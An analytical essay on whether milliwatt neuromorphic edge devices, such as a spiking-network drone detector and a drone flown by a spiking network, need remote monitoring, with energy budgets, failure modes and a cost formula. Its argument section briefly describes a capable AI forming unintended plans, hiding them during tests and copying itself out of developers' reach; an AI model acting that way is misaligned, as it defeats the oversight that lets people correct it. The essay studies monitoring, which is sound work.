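# Whether low-capability neuromorphic edge systems make the loss of monitoring matter little

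## Why a small spiking system might not need watching

Neuromorphic computing is the design of computer hardware modeled on nervous tissue. *Roadmap to Neuromorphic Computing with Emerging Technologies* (2024) credits Carver Mead with coining the term in the late 1980s. Several manufacturers now offer neuromorphic chips, most of which run spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of the continuous numbers used in ordinary neural networks. The smallest chips draw about a thousandth of a watt, so a device built around one can work for months on a single battery, in a field or under a bridge, with no link to anyone who could monitor it.

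Safety researchers would normally count the missing link as a loss, because many plans for keeping AI systems safe rely on monitoring, in which people or software able to step in observe a deployed system. One view, called the low-capability argument here, holds that a system this small and narrow cannot do serious harm and can therefore safely run unmonitored. The argument depends on facts about the hardware, so those come first.

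### Chips that compute when something happens

In a conventional computer, every number has to cross a shared channel between the memory and the processor before the processor can use it. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes this channel as a bottleneck that slows the machine and raises its energy use. *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (2026), a paper on turning ordinary neural networks into spiking ones, gives energy figures that come from a 2014 conference paper by Mark Horowitz. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, 350 to 700 times as much as the multiplication. Fetching them from a small 8-kilobyte memory right beside the processor takes only 10. Neuromorphic hardware reduces the energy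 spent on fetching by keeping memory next to the circuits that compute.

Spikes bring a further saving. A spiking neuron keeps a running total, its membrane potential. Incoming spikes raise the total (or lower it, where a connection has a negative weight), the total leaks away with time, and when it reaches a threshold the neuron sends out a spike of its own. Engineers call this a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Lundström-Imanov and Yilmaz (2026), in *EdgeSpike*, use an update equivalent to this one:

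u(t) = β × (u(t−1) − θ × s(t−1)) + I(t)

Here u is the membrane potential, β is the share of it that carries over from one time step to the next, and θ is the threshold. The term s(t−1) is 1 if the neuron fired on the previous step and 0 otherwise. I(t) is the sum of the weights of all connections on which a spike has just arrived. The neuron fires whenever u(t) is at least θ. After firing, it subtracts θ from the potential and keeps the surplus, which engineers call a soft reset.

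Take a neuron with β = 0.8, a threshold of 1 and a single input of weight 0.5, starting from zero:

| Step | Input spike? | Calculation | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 × 0 + 0.5 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.5 | 0.90 | none |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.5 | 1.22 | spike |
| 4 | no | 0.8 × (1.22 − 1) | 0.18 | none |
| 5 | no | 0.8 × 0.18 | 0.14 | none |
| 6 | yes | 0.8 × 0.14 + 0.5 | 0.61 | none |

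Three spikes in a row make this neuron fire. If the same input spiked only every fourth step, the neuron would never fire, because its potential would rise no higher than about 0.85. The neuron responds to the timing of its input as well as the amount, which makes it suited to signals such as sound, vibration and movement.

The energy saving comes from the term I(t). A unit in an ordinary network multiplies every input by its weight and adds up the products. A spike is either present or absent, so a spiking neuron only has to add the weights of the active connections. In the figures above, an 8-bit addition uses 0.03 picojoules, less than a hundredth of the energy of the floating-point multiplication. An 8-bit multiplication, which is a fairer comparison, uses 0.2 picojoules, about seven times as much as the addition.

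Yao, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip*, combined these ideas in Speck, a chip of 6.1 by 4.9 millimetres with a built-in event camera. Each of the camera's 128 × 128 pixels reports only changes in brightness, at the moment they occur, so a still scene produces almost no data. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) says such cameras produce less data, with less delay and lower power, than cameras that record whole frames at fixed intervals. Speck also has 328,000 spiking neurons and no central clock, so each block of circuitry works only when data reach it. The processor draws 0.42 milliwatts when it has nothing to process. On public recordings of human movement, the system ran on as little as 0.70 milliwatts. Yao and colleagues found that ordinary spiking networks fire at much the same rate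 whatever the input, so to reach this low figure they added an attention mechanism that makes the network use less energy on unimportant input.

Chips like this suit edge devices, which process data where their sensors are rather than in a data centre. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that today's neuromorphic technology fits low-power edge computing and robotics far better than data centres, though large machines such as Intel's billion-neuron Hala Point also exist. IEEE Spectrum describes BrainChip's Akida Pico, which draws a milliwatt or less, and names Innatera's T1 and SynSense's Xylo as similar products. Here, "milliwatt system" means any system whose sensing and computing together draw roughly 1 to 100 milliwatts. An AA battery holds about 3 watt-hours, enough to run Speck at 0.70 milliwatts for about 4,300 hours, or about six months, before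 accounting for conversion losses and other components on the circuit board.

### What the operator loses with the link

A radio changes this energy budget. If a small transmitter draws 100 milliwatts while sending, continuous transmission would drain the same battery in 30 hours. A one-second message each day would use only 0.1 joules, compared with the 60 joules the chip itself uses in a day. So energy limits rule out continuous remote monitoring but rarely a short daily message. When a device goes entirely unobserved, it is usually because no receiver is in range, someone jams or forbids the signal, or the owner does not want to pay for the service. Some buyers may even prefer a device that sends nothing. SecurityWeek's *Spiking Neural Networks* presents "built-in privacy" as one of the attractions of these chips.

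The effect of losing the link depends on which parts of monitoring it carried. Status messages show that the device is running, how full its battery is and whether its self-test passed; without them, operators cannot tell a dead sensor from a quiet site. Logs let an investigator reconstruct what the sensor picked up before a failure and how the network responded to it. Inspecting the weights shows whether the network is still the one the developer tested. Remote updates correct flaws found after deployment, and remote shutdown stops a device that is doing damage while someone works out why.

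Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, come closest to describing this loss for neuromorphic hardware. They note that such devices often work in safety-critical places with limited connectivity or human oversight, and they warn that a device which keeps learning without an audit trail may behave in ways that nobody can reproduce or explain. They are mainly worried about on-chip learning, where the chip changes its own weights after deployment. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* points out that most neuromorphic processors still depend on training done elsewhere. The developer then already has a copy of the weights, so inspecting the device in the field adds only a check for corruption or tampering.

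Losing a channel can also have a security benefit. A receiver that accepts updates and shutdown commands from the operator may also accept them from an intruder who has stolen the operator's keys. A device with no receiver can't be attacked this way, although an intruder who finds the device can still open the case.

### The low-capability argument

In its barest form the argument has three premises:

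1. Power limits the size of the network that a device can run.
2. The size of a network limits its capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks it can perform.
3. Serious harm needs capability.

It follows that a milliwatt system cannot do serious harm, and that its operator gives up little by leaving it unmonitored.

Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. A language model with a billion 8-bit weights has to read all of them to produce each word or part of a word. If the weights sit in a separate memory chip, reading them takes at least 0.16 joules by the figures given earlier, so a device with 10 milliwatts available would need about 16 seconds for each one. Keeping the weights on the processor chip avoids most of that traffic, but then the area of silicon limits the size of the network. Speck fits about 11,000 neurons into a square millimetre. These are limits of present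 hardware, not laws of nature. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than any machine of comparable ability, and a more efficient chip could run a larger network on the same battery.

The second premise is widely accepted as a rule of thumb, and laws that classify AI models by training compute rely on something like it. But a system's size limits the range of things it can do much more than how well it can do any one of them. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, and a milliwatt network may likewise be excellent at the one task its developer trained it for.

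The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which a defender can put much more strongly than the list does. Much of the case for watching advanced AI systems concerns strategic behaviour. A capable model might form a plan that its developers did not intend, hide the plan during tests and copy itself to a machine out of their reach. Each step requires something that a small spiking classifier lacks. Planning requires representing future states and the actions that lead to them, whereas the classifier turns a stretch of sensor data into one of a few labels. Deception requires a model of what somebody else believes. *Edge Intelligence with Spiking Neural Networks* mentions a spiking classifier that tells malts apart by their smell, and nothing in that classifier's inputs or training concerns people or their beliefs. To copy itself, a system needs a channel to another computer and the ability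 to use it.

The missing link that keeps the operator from reaching the device also keeps the device from reaching anything else, which helps the defender. Testing may also be more reliable for a small system. Developers of large models worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it, which is one reason to keep watching after release. A small network with fixed weights cannot tell that it is being tested. Given the same input, the same starting state and sound hardware, it produces the same output in the laboratory and in the field. Thorough testing before deployment could therefore replace much of the later monitoring. The weakness in this argument is that weather, wear and unfamiliar surroundings produce signals that nobody thought to test.

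The third premise has a more basic problem. It is plausible for harms that a system must bring about through its own capability, but false for harms that somebody has wired to its output. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, explains that Sydney, a chatbot whose aims did not match those of its makers, did little harm because it could affect the world only through conversation. Sydney was far more capable than anything that runs on a milliwatt, but it lacked authority, meaning what a system's output can set off without a person's approval. A system with little capability can also have a lot of authority. A float switch that opens a sluice gate has almost no capability, yet it can flood a village if it sticks.

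### Which harms the argument covers

The phrase "serious harm" covers several different things, and the argument does not fare equally well with all of them.

The argument is strongest for loss of control, where a system pursues ends that its operators reject and resists their attempts to correct it. Such resistance takes planning, and usually some understanding of the operators. A fixed network of a few hundred thousand spiking neurons that only labels sensor data poses almost no risk of this, whether or not it has a radio.

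A system can cause an accident without any intention and with very little capability. A detector can miss something or report something that isn't there, and the damage depends on how its output is used. If the output only lights a lamp for a person who will go and look, a wrong answer means a wasted walk, but if it drives a motor or a valve, the same error has a physical effect before anyone checks it. Low capability can even make accidents more likely, since a very small network may be unable to detect that a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

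In cases of misuse, a person supplies the plan and the bad intention, so the device has to contribute only the one narrow skill that the person lacks or cannot apply in enough places at once. A cheap sensor that recognises a particular voice or vehicle would be enough for some purposes. Monitoring by the owner does not help when the owner is misusing the device, so the monitoring that matters here is the manufacturer's or the state's, such as sales records, expiring licences or remote locks.

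A failure too small to mention in one device adds up to a large total harm across a million of them. Worse, the units may share a flaw or meet the same condition and fail on the same day, which is called common-cause failure. The argument covers only one device at a time, so it doesn't account for what a million copies do together.

### Who comes near the argument

No published source seems to state the low-capability argument outright, and the three premises above are a reconstruction. Several authors come near it.

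The closest work is by Can Rager and Kyle Webster, who studied an exotic kind of neuromorphic hardware in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*. To make it, a manufacturer puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires onto an insulating surface, where the wires settle into a random tangle. Electrical signals then change how well the junctions between the wires conduct. In their summary, Rager and Webster conclude that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from these nanowire devices than from conventional hardware, because standard architectures have received heavy investment and the problems of making nanowire devices are unsolved. They also expect neuromorphic devices to be the first choice for specialised edge devices, because neuromorphic hardware uses little energy.

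In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) observed that short-term memory dominates in present nanowire networks, which makes it less likely that the networks could improve themselves over long periods. They still asked researchers to track the risk, since long-term memory or better control over how the wires reorganise would raise it. They also recommended paying people who already build the hardware to work on its safety. As a sign of neglect, they cited a recent 97-page review of the field that gave one paragraph to misaligned AI. They answered the objection that neuromorphic hardware is developing too slowly to matter by saying that they knew of no published forecast that would settle the point, and they invited one.

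Their reassurance is about advanced AI, and so mostly about loss of control. It does not cover accidents or the combined harm from many units, and both become more pressing if their own forecast is right. In the 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post that preceded the paper, Rager and Webster wrote that the shift from central computing clusters to distributed edge devices favours neuromorphic hardware, which would then spread in the form that is hardest to monitor.

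Other papers make remarks that resemble this argument but have a different basis. *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* states in its NeurIPS conference checklist that the work has "no foreseeable direct negative societal impact" because the research is foundational. That reason depends on the work's distance from any application, and would apply equally to a method for very large networks. *Making BREAD* (2018) predicted that neuromorphic chips would power remote computation "at the milliwatt scale". It expected society to balance privacy, ethical and environmental concerns against convenience, productivity and safety, which places safety among the technology's benefits.

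### A yardstick for the cases

Whether a particular system needs watching is partly a matter of quantity, and a rough formula helps to keep the quantities apart:

yearly benefit of monitoring ≈ units deployed × harmful failures per unit-year × harm per failure × share of that harm that monitoring would prevent

The operator then weighs this benefit against the yearly drawbacks of monitoring, which include spending on equipment and staff, shorter battery life, lost privacy and the risk that an intruder uses the link. According to the low-capability argument, one factor, the harm per failure, is so small in milliwatt systems that the benefit stays below these drawbacks, whatever the other three factors are.

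The following example and its figures are invented to illustrate the formula. A firm installs 10,000 spiking vibration sensors on heating pumps in the cellars of apartment buildings. Each sensor lights a lamp when a bearing begins to wear out. Each year, one sensor in fifty fails in a way that does damage, and the late repair costs an extra €500. Radio monitoring would cost €12 per unit per year and prevent 40 percent of the loss, because it would catch dead batteries and loose sensors but not wrong classifications. In a second version, the chip can also switch off the pump on its own, and a wrong shutdown during a frost bursts pipes at a cost of €20,000. For simplicity, the failure rate is the same in both versions.

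| | Lamp only | Chip may stop the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful failures per unit-year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harm per failure | €500 | €20,000 |
| Share that monitoring prevents | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Yearly benefit | €40,000 | €1,600,000 |
| Yearly cost | €120,000 | €120,000 |

Monitoring costs three times what it saves for the lamp, so the low-capability argument is right there, but it is wrong by a wide margin for the pump. The chip, the network and its capability are the same in both columns, so the difference comes only from the system's authority.

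If failures are independent, the number of sensors has little effect on whether monitoring is worthwhile, because the benefit and, at a fixed price per unit, the cost grow in proportion. Common-cause failure can make it worth monitoring a sample even where monitoring every sensor would waste money. Suppose that the firm trained its network on recordings made in summer, and that once in twenty years a hard winter thickens the grease in the bearings and blinds every sensor at once. At €500 per sensor, that adds an expected €250,000 a year to the losses of the lamp-only product. The firm can notice the problem by watching 100 of its 10,000 sensors, which costs €1,200 a year. If the early warning lets caretakers check enough pumps by hand to avoid half the damage, it is worth €125,000 a year.

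Two of the factors are hard to estimate. One is the failure rate, because nobody counts the failures in an unmonitored fleet. An operator may say that the devices have caused no trouble only because there was no way to report any. Tests before deployment give a first estimate, and monitoring a sample of the devices gives a better one.

The share of harm that monitoring would prevent depends on how fast the harm happens. Speck processes a single spike in 3.36 microseconds, and a system that acts on its output at once can do harm before the device has sent a message. For failures that fast, the share is close to zero, and the formula gives monitoring a low value even when the harm is grave. The system may still be unsafe, so protection has to come from somewhere else, for example from a local guard, a simple program on the device that needs no radio, checks each action against fixed limits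 and overrides those that break them.

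## A battery-powered drone detector on a 10-milliwatt chip

A drone detector from the Swedish Defence Research Agency fits the low-capability argument about as well as any real device. Its only task is to detect small drones overhead, and its only output is an alarm. *Drone Detection Using a Low-Power Neuromorphic Virtual Tripwire* (Eldeborg Lundin, Winzell et al., 2025) describes a row of these units on the ground, with cameras pointed at the sky and overlapping fields of view. A drone that crosses the row sets off the unit below it, so the alarm also shows where the drone crossed.

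The team wanted a device that could be left for months in places without mains power, including contested territory. Radar has a longer range than a camera, but it is expensive and its emissions give away its position. A radio receiver can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that navigates by itself has no link to detect. A camera emits nothing and can detect both kinds of drone. Large batteries are hard to carry and hide, so the unit has to run on very little power.

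### A network with two answers

Each unit uses Speck, the event-camera chip described earlier, which SynSense sells. Speck can't train a network itself, so the team trained the network on a desktop graphics processor (GPU) and loaded the finished weights onto the chip. The network has eight layers, one fewer than the most Speck allows. The first four respond to small patterns anywhere in the picture, and the last four combine those responses. The final layer has two neurons, one for "drone" and one for "no drone", and the one that fires more often gives the answer.

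The team left the leak out of these neurons because on Speck it needs an external clock and uses substantially more power. This means β is 1 in the equation given earlier. Paredes-Vallés, Miyatani and Scheper (2025), in *Realizing Fully-Integrated, Low-Power, Event-Based Pupil Tracking with Neuromorphic Hardware*, built an eye tracker on the same chip. They point out that the state of a neuron without a leak depends only on the order of its input spikes and not on their exact timing.

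For training, the team cut its recordings into 50-millisecond samples, long enough for a propeller at 9,000 revolutions a minute to turn seven or eight times. A spike either happens or doesn't, so it has no gradual slope for the usual training method to follow. The team used a smooth substitute, called a surrogate gradient, and trained the network much like any other.

All the real recordings came from one overcast day in February 2024, at an open field and a forest meadow in southern Sweden. The team flew three commercial quadcopters (a Parrot Anafi, a DJI Air and an Autel Evo 2) at heights from 5 to 25 metres. For examples without a drone, they recorded moving branches and thrown balls. They kept every recording of the DJI Air out of the training set to test the detector on a drone model it had not seen.

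### Reliable up to about 15 metres

The team had trouble training the spiking network on all heights at once, so they trained a separate network for each height. Those trained at 15, 20 or 25 metres did poorly even at the height they were trained on, probably because the recordings contained too little information. The network trained at 10 metres did best, and the team put it on the chip. It detected drones well at and around that height. In one recording of a drone climbing from about 5 metres to more than 20, the chip's output was consistently correct up to about 15 metres and only sporadically correct above that.

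A conventional network with the same layout did well at every height. It had the advantage of training on all the heights, but the spiking network failed to learn from the same data, which is a weakness. The range also depends on the lens, which the team says is easy to change.

To test what the network was responding to, the team used a computer model of a drone to make artificial recordings with spinning propellers and with the propellers removed. Accuracy did not drop without propellers, so the network almost certainly recognizes drones by the shape of the body. An earlier detector by Stewart and colleagues used the rhythm of the propellers instead and reached 19 metres, but it had a sharper camera and a computer that drew about 5 watts. Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues think restoring the leak might help at greater heights, where a drone covers only a few pixels and has little visible shape.

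The network caught considerably more drones on the chip than in simulation, and the team did not investigate why. Another network might do worse on the chip than its simulation predicts. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues also ran each of their on-chip tests five times, because the hardware gives slightly different results from run to run even when the network is fixed. Developers therefore need to test a network on Speck itself before deploying it.

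### Six months to 1.3 years on one battery

The camera and chip together draw 1.48 milliwatts when idle, and each spike that arrives at a connection adds a little more. With the trained network, this extra power ranges from 0.3 milliwatts when no drone is visible to 5.65 milliwatts when one is, so the total is 1.78 to 7.13 milliwatts.

Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues assume a battery of 37 watt-hours, about as much as a dozen AA cells, that loses 3 percent of its charge a month by itself. That loss of 1.11 watt-hours a month equals a constant drain of 1.52 milliwatts, almost as much as the detector uses while the sky is empty.

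| | No drone in view | Drone always in view |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1.78 mW | 7.13 mW |
| Self-discharge | 1.52 mW | 1.52 mW |
| Total | 3.30 mW | 8.65 mW |
| Battery life | 11,200 hours (1.3 years) | 4,300 hours (6 months) |

This agrees with the published range of 6 months to 1.3 years. The team estimated that the conventional network on an Nvidia TX1, a GPU for edge devices, would drain the same battery in about 14 hours. But nearly all of the TX1's 2.64 watts is idle power. The team estimated that running the network adds only 0.74 milliwatts, which is within the range of the spiking network. The neuromorphic chip's advantage comes from its very low idle power, and a conventional processor with low idle power would close part of the gap.

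The figures also cover only the chip. According to Paredes-Vallés and colleagues, SynSense's development kit draws about 0.6 watts, which would empty the battery in two and a half days. They designed their own circuit board for the eye tracker, but its microcontroller still averaged 13.6 milliwatts while reading two Speck chips 100 times a second and handling a Bluetooth link. With a microcontroller like that, the drone detector would last about three months under an empty sky. A detector could read its chip much less often than an eye tracker does, so a year is plausible, but that is an estimate for a device the Swedish team has not built.

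### When silence looks like an empty sky

Suppose the deployed units contact the operator only to raise an alarm. Karic, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Overhead in Sensor Nodes*, call this result-based sending and recommend it for saving energy. For example, a device that checks crops for disease need not report healthy plants. The drawback is that a unit may be silent either because there is no drone overhead or because it has stopped working.

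A blocked lens is an obvious cause, since a lens that points upward collects snow, leaves and bird droppings. An ordinary camera with a covered lens would produce a black picture, which a simple program could recognise. An event camera produces almost no output whether its lens is covered or the sky is still, so a program could not easily tell the two apart from the output.

The effects of changing weather are harder to predict. The training recordings had an even grey background, whereas broken cloud, rain and falling snow put moving edges in front of the camera. These might set off false alarms or hide a drone. They also increase energy use, because the network has to process every event they trigger. A unit below a branch that sways all winter would move from the left column of the table towards the right one, and its battery could run out months before the operator expects.

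New types of drone are a further problem. The DJI Air was new to the network, but it is a small quadcopter like the two in the training set. A fixed-wing drone looks quite different, and a network that relies on shape may well miss it. Every unit runs the same weights, so if one misses the new type, the whole row probably will. An attacker could trigger this common-cause failure by buying a different type of drone.

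Ordinary faults can also make a unit fail early. *System for Measurement of Electric Energy Using Beacons with Optical Sensors* (Marcul, Brzozowski and Janicki, 2024) reports a radio node that was expected to draw about 50 microamperes while asleep but drew about 490. Marcul and colleagues suspected that a software error had left parts of the processor switched on. The same extra current in the drone detector would add about 1.5 milliwatts and cut its life under an empty sky from 15 months to less than 11. Marcul and colleagues found the problem because they were measuring the current, and nobody measures the current of a unit in a field.

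False alarms are different because the operator receives them. They could be frequent, since the detector judges about 20 samples a second, or 1.7 million a day. An error on one in 100,000 empty samples would cause 17 false alarms a day unless the software waits for several detections in a row. The team's tests provide little evidence of the false alarm rate in the field, where a drone may appear for a few minutes a year, because they used recordings made to contain drones. An operator would notice frequent false alarms within days and could fix the problem or switch the unit off, but nobody would notice missed drones until one had done some damage.

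The low-capability argument is right that this network poses almost no risk of loss of control, and its alarm goes to a person who can check it (unless someone connects the alarm to a larger system or a weapon). Although the detector has almost no authority, its failure can still do harm because people rely on it to warn them. A commander who believes that the row of detectors is working may post no lookout on that side, so a single dead unit leaves a gap that nobody is guarding. How bad the harm gets depends on what the drone is carrying, not on the size of the network.

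People who build such systems already plan for silent failures. SAPIENT, a British standard for connecting sensors that NATO members also use against drones, includes a status message for this purpose. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) describes a SAPIENT sensor sending status heartbeats as well as detections. The *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, lists the status report among the messages of normal operation. The idea is older than the standard, and *Cross-Layer Design to Maintain Earthquake Sensor Network Connectivity After Loss of Infrastructure* (2012) proposed a heartbeat for earthquake sensors because a sensor with a timing error might fail to trigger a warning. In one check, the server sends a sensor a random number and sees whether the same number comes back.

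### The energy cost of a status message

Eldeborg Lundin and colleagues left the radio out of their power figures, so the energy per message has to come from other measurements. In *Energy-Aware LoRaWAN Design for Long-Lived Agricultural Sensing*, Dickinson, Nagaraja and Ahmed (2026) tested two circuit boards that use LoRaWAN, a low-power, long-range radio standard for small messages. The boards sent messages of 15 to 45 bytes and waited for an acknowledgement after each one. One board used 0.035 to 0.355 joules per message and the other 0.070 to 0.566 joules. Both used the most energy at the slowest setting, which has the longest range. Measurements by Karic and colleagues on different hardware give 0.13 to 0.64 joules for a one-byte message.

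When the sky is empty, the detector and the battery's self-discharge together use 285 joules a day. The next table adds status messages at 0.566 joules each, the highest figure from Dickinson and colleagues.

| Status messages | Energy per day | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 J | 467 days |
| One a day | 0.6 J | 466 days |
| One an hour | 14 J | 446 days |
| One every five minutes | 163 J | 297 days |
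| One after another without a pause | 9,600 J | 14 days |

Sending one message a day shortens the battery's fifteen-month life by one day, and sending one an hour shortens it by only three weeks. Continuous telemetry would drain the battery in two weeks, and LoRaWAN's rules would prohibit it because they limit each device to transmitting less than 1 percent of the time. A message at the slowest setting takes about 2.6 seconds to send, so the limit allows roughly one message every four or five minutes. The measurements for this detector support the earlier rough estimate, and hourly messages are practical as well as daily ones.

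The choice of radio board affects battery life more than the daily message does. Dickinson and colleagues measured a sleep current of 104 microamperes on one board and 0.06 on the other. The first board would use 33 joules a day while asleep, shortening the detector's life by seven weeks. But the detector needs a radio to raise an alarm anyway, so monitoring does not add this drain. Regular reporting has also worked in the field. Dickinson and colleagues have run farm sensors on the less efficient board for two years and eight months, on roughly hourly cycles, with small solar panels to recharge the batteries.

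LoRaWAN needs a receiving station within range. Marcul and colleagues sent messages about 360 metres through dense city streets to an indoor station, and the range in open country is usually several kilometres. Where there is no station, the detector may be able to use the mobile network. Karic and colleagues measured 1.5 to 1.7 joules for a one-byte message over the mobile standards LTE-M and NB-IoT. *Exploring the Initial Performance of NB-IoT NTN over GEO* (2026) reports that an NB-IoT connection through a geostationary satellite uses about three to five times as much energy as one on the ground. A satellite message would therefore use about 5 to 9 joules, and sending one a day would shorten battery life by one to two weeks.

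A military user has a stronger reason than saving energy to limit the units' transmissions. The detector's advantage over radar is that it emits nothing, and a daily transmission gives an enemy with direction-finding equipment a chance to locate it. An alarm carries the same risk, but alarms are rare, and the drone has already arrived when one is sent. Shorter messages at irregular times reduce the risk without removing it. A power station or an airport has no reason to hide its detectors and could have them report every hour.

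### What a daily message can reveal

Fifteen bytes are enough for the battery voltage, the number of alarms and the number of camera events since the last message. The voltage shows whether the battery is running down too fast. A missing message suggests that the unit is dead, jammed or stolen. The event count can reveal a blocked lens. Even a quiet sky produces events as it brightens at dawn and as birds and insects cross it, so a unit that counts far fewer events than its neighbours probably has something on its lens. But a thin layer of snow might let through enough light to produce a normal count. A picture would show whether the lens was covered, but Speck's low-power output cannot send one because it reports only the activity of up to 15 neurons.

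Suppose a row has 100 units, five of them die at random times during the year, and a crew inspects the row once a year. A dead unit then stays in place for six months on average, so a drone that crosses at a random point has a 2.5 percent chance of meeting one. If the units instead send a daily message and replacing a dead one takes a week, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. An attacker who has found a gap, or made one by covering a lens, can choose to cross there and so gains even more from an unmonitored row.

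The operator can also send instructions over the link, though only slowly. A LoRaWAN device in the default mode listens only briefly after each message it sends (Sanchez-Vital, Casals and colleagues, 2024, *Energy performance of LR-FHSS*). If the unit sends one message a day, an instruction may take up to a day to reach it. That would be too slow to stop a machine that was doing damage, but it is quick enough to change a detector's alarm threshold.

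A working unit whose network fails to recognise a new type of drone would still report a normal day, so its status messages won't reveal the failure. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues trained their eye tracker to estimate its own uncertainty. Its median error was 7.3 pixels over all samples and 3.7 pixels on the tenth of samples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. But a network learns such estimates from its training recordings, so the estimated uncertainty may stay low for something that those recordings never contained. Flying a few current drone models over the row each season would show more directly which of them set off an alarm. Since all the units run the same weights, testing a handful in different surroundings would be enough.

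## A drone flown by a spiking network

The Swedish detector can only raise an alarm, and a person decides what to do next. Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands let a spiking network steer a flying drone. The network has 28,800 neurons, less than a tenth of the number that fit on a Speck chip. Low capability alone doesn't make a system harmless, since this drone can do more harm than the detector despite its small network.

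### From 35 neurons to 28,800

The Delft group started with a much smaller network. Dupeyroux, Hagenaars and colleagues (2020), in *Neuromorphic control for optic-flow-based landings of MAVs using the Loihi processor*, landed a quadcopter using 35 neurons on Loihi, an Intel neuromorphic research chip. The network set only the thrust. Conventional software estimated the drone's motion from an ordinary camera, and a motion-capture system with tracking cameras around the room held the drone's horizontal position.

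Three years later, in *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2023) presented what they called the first fully neuromorphic vision-to-control pipeline for a freely flying drone. *Science Robotics* published a revised version under the same title (Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2024). Paredes-Vallés later worked on the eye tracker described above.

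The word "fully" needs some qualification, because Loihi runs only the vision network. An ordinary computer on the drone crops the camera's output beforehand and converts the network's spikes into commands afterwards. A standard autopilot then turns those commands into motor speeds.

### How image motion becomes thrust

The drone weighs 994 grams and carries an event camera that points at the floor. When the drone moves, the image of the floor shifts, and the size and direction of the shift show how the drone is flying.

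Estimating the motion of the whole picture would have taken too many neurons. The smallest earlier spiking network for the task had 3.7 million, while the two Loihi chips on the drone hold about 262,000. The team therefore used only the four corners of the picture, reducing each to 16 × 16 pixels and keeping at most 90 events from it in every 5-millisecond window. Each corner has its own copy of the network, with 7,200 neurons and 506,400 connections, which estimates the horizontal and vertical motion there.

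Over a flat floor, these eight numbers are enough to estimate the drone's motion. Sideways flight shifts all four corners in the same direction, descent spreads them outwards, and a turn rotates them around the centre. A linear layer, which only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results, can separate these patterns. The controller is also linear and has nine inputs: four motion estimates, the roll and pitch angles, and three target values from the user. Its four outputs are the thrust, the roll angle, the pitch angle and the turning rate, so it has 36 weights. The team merged the two linear steps into one matrix multiplication, and the complete loop runs about 200 times a second.

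Image motion reveals the drone's speed divided by its height, but neither of them separately. A drone that sinks at 1 metre per second from a height of 2 metres produces the same motion as one that sinks at 2 metres per second from 4 metres. This ratio is still enough for a landing. In one test the user set it to 0.5 per second, and a drone that holds it there comes down along the curve

h(t) = h₀ × e^(−0.5t)

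where h₀ is the starting height and t is the time in seconds. The height halves every 1.4 seconds, so a drone that starts at 2.5 metres is 10 centimetres above the floor after 6.4 seconds, and it slows down all the way without ever measuring its height.

The team trained the vision network on 25 minutes of unlabelled recordings from the drone's camera. A moving edge leaves a smear of events across the picture. If the network has estimated the motion correctly, shifting each event back along that motion gathers the smear into a sharp edge, so sharpness can serve as the training signal. The team evolved the controller in a simulator. For about 25,000 generations, they made random changes to 100 candidate controllers and kept the best, then put the winner on the real drone without retraining it.

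### Where it fails

In flight tests, the drone hovered, landed, moved sideways and flew a square while a user changed its targets. These maneuvers depend on a flat, still floor with rich texture. The network has no representation of obstacles and no destination of its own. It only controls the drone to match the motion the user requests.

The 36-weight controller keeps no record of past errors, so it cannot correct one that persists. In sideways flight it never reached the fastest target and barely reached the middle one, whereas a hand-tuned conventional controller with the same vision network reached both. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues also kept the motion-capture system running as a failsafe, so these flights did have monitoring.

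Changes in lighting were a harder test. The drone landed in dim light and under flickering lamps, which make the camera produce many events unrelated to motion. In the darkest setting, the camera produced almost no events, and the motion estimates were too inaccurate for a successful landing. The linear layer turns whatever spikes arrive into a thrust command, because it has no output that means "too dark to see".

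### What 27 microjoules leaves out

The abstract of the 2023 preprint gives the energy use as 27 microjoules per inference, where an inference is one pass of the camera's data through the network. The figure is correct, but it covers only the extra energy for running the network and leaves out what the chip draws when idle. The journal version replaced it in the abstract with 0.94 watts of idle power and 7 to 12 milliwatts for the network. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues compared Loihi with the Jetson Nano, a small GPU computer from Nvidia:

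| Hardware and network | Idle power | Added by the network | Total | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi board, spiking network | 0.94 W | 0.007–0.012 W | 0.95 W | 274–1,637 |
| Jetson Nano, same spiking network | 1.04–1.06 W | 1.92–1.95 W | 2.98 W | 25–26 |
| Jetson Nano, ordinary network | 1.04–1.07 W | 2.23–2.27 W | 3.3 W | 80–83 |

Loihi is faster and draws about a third of the power, but this advantage is much smaller than the comparison of added power suggests. At the drone's 200 inferences per second, 0.95 watts is about 4.8 millijoules per inference, some 175 times the figure in the preprint's abstract. The team took these measurements on a bench. The Loihi stick on the drone cannot measure its own power, so they used a board with 32 Loihi chips and loaded the data into its memory beforehand.

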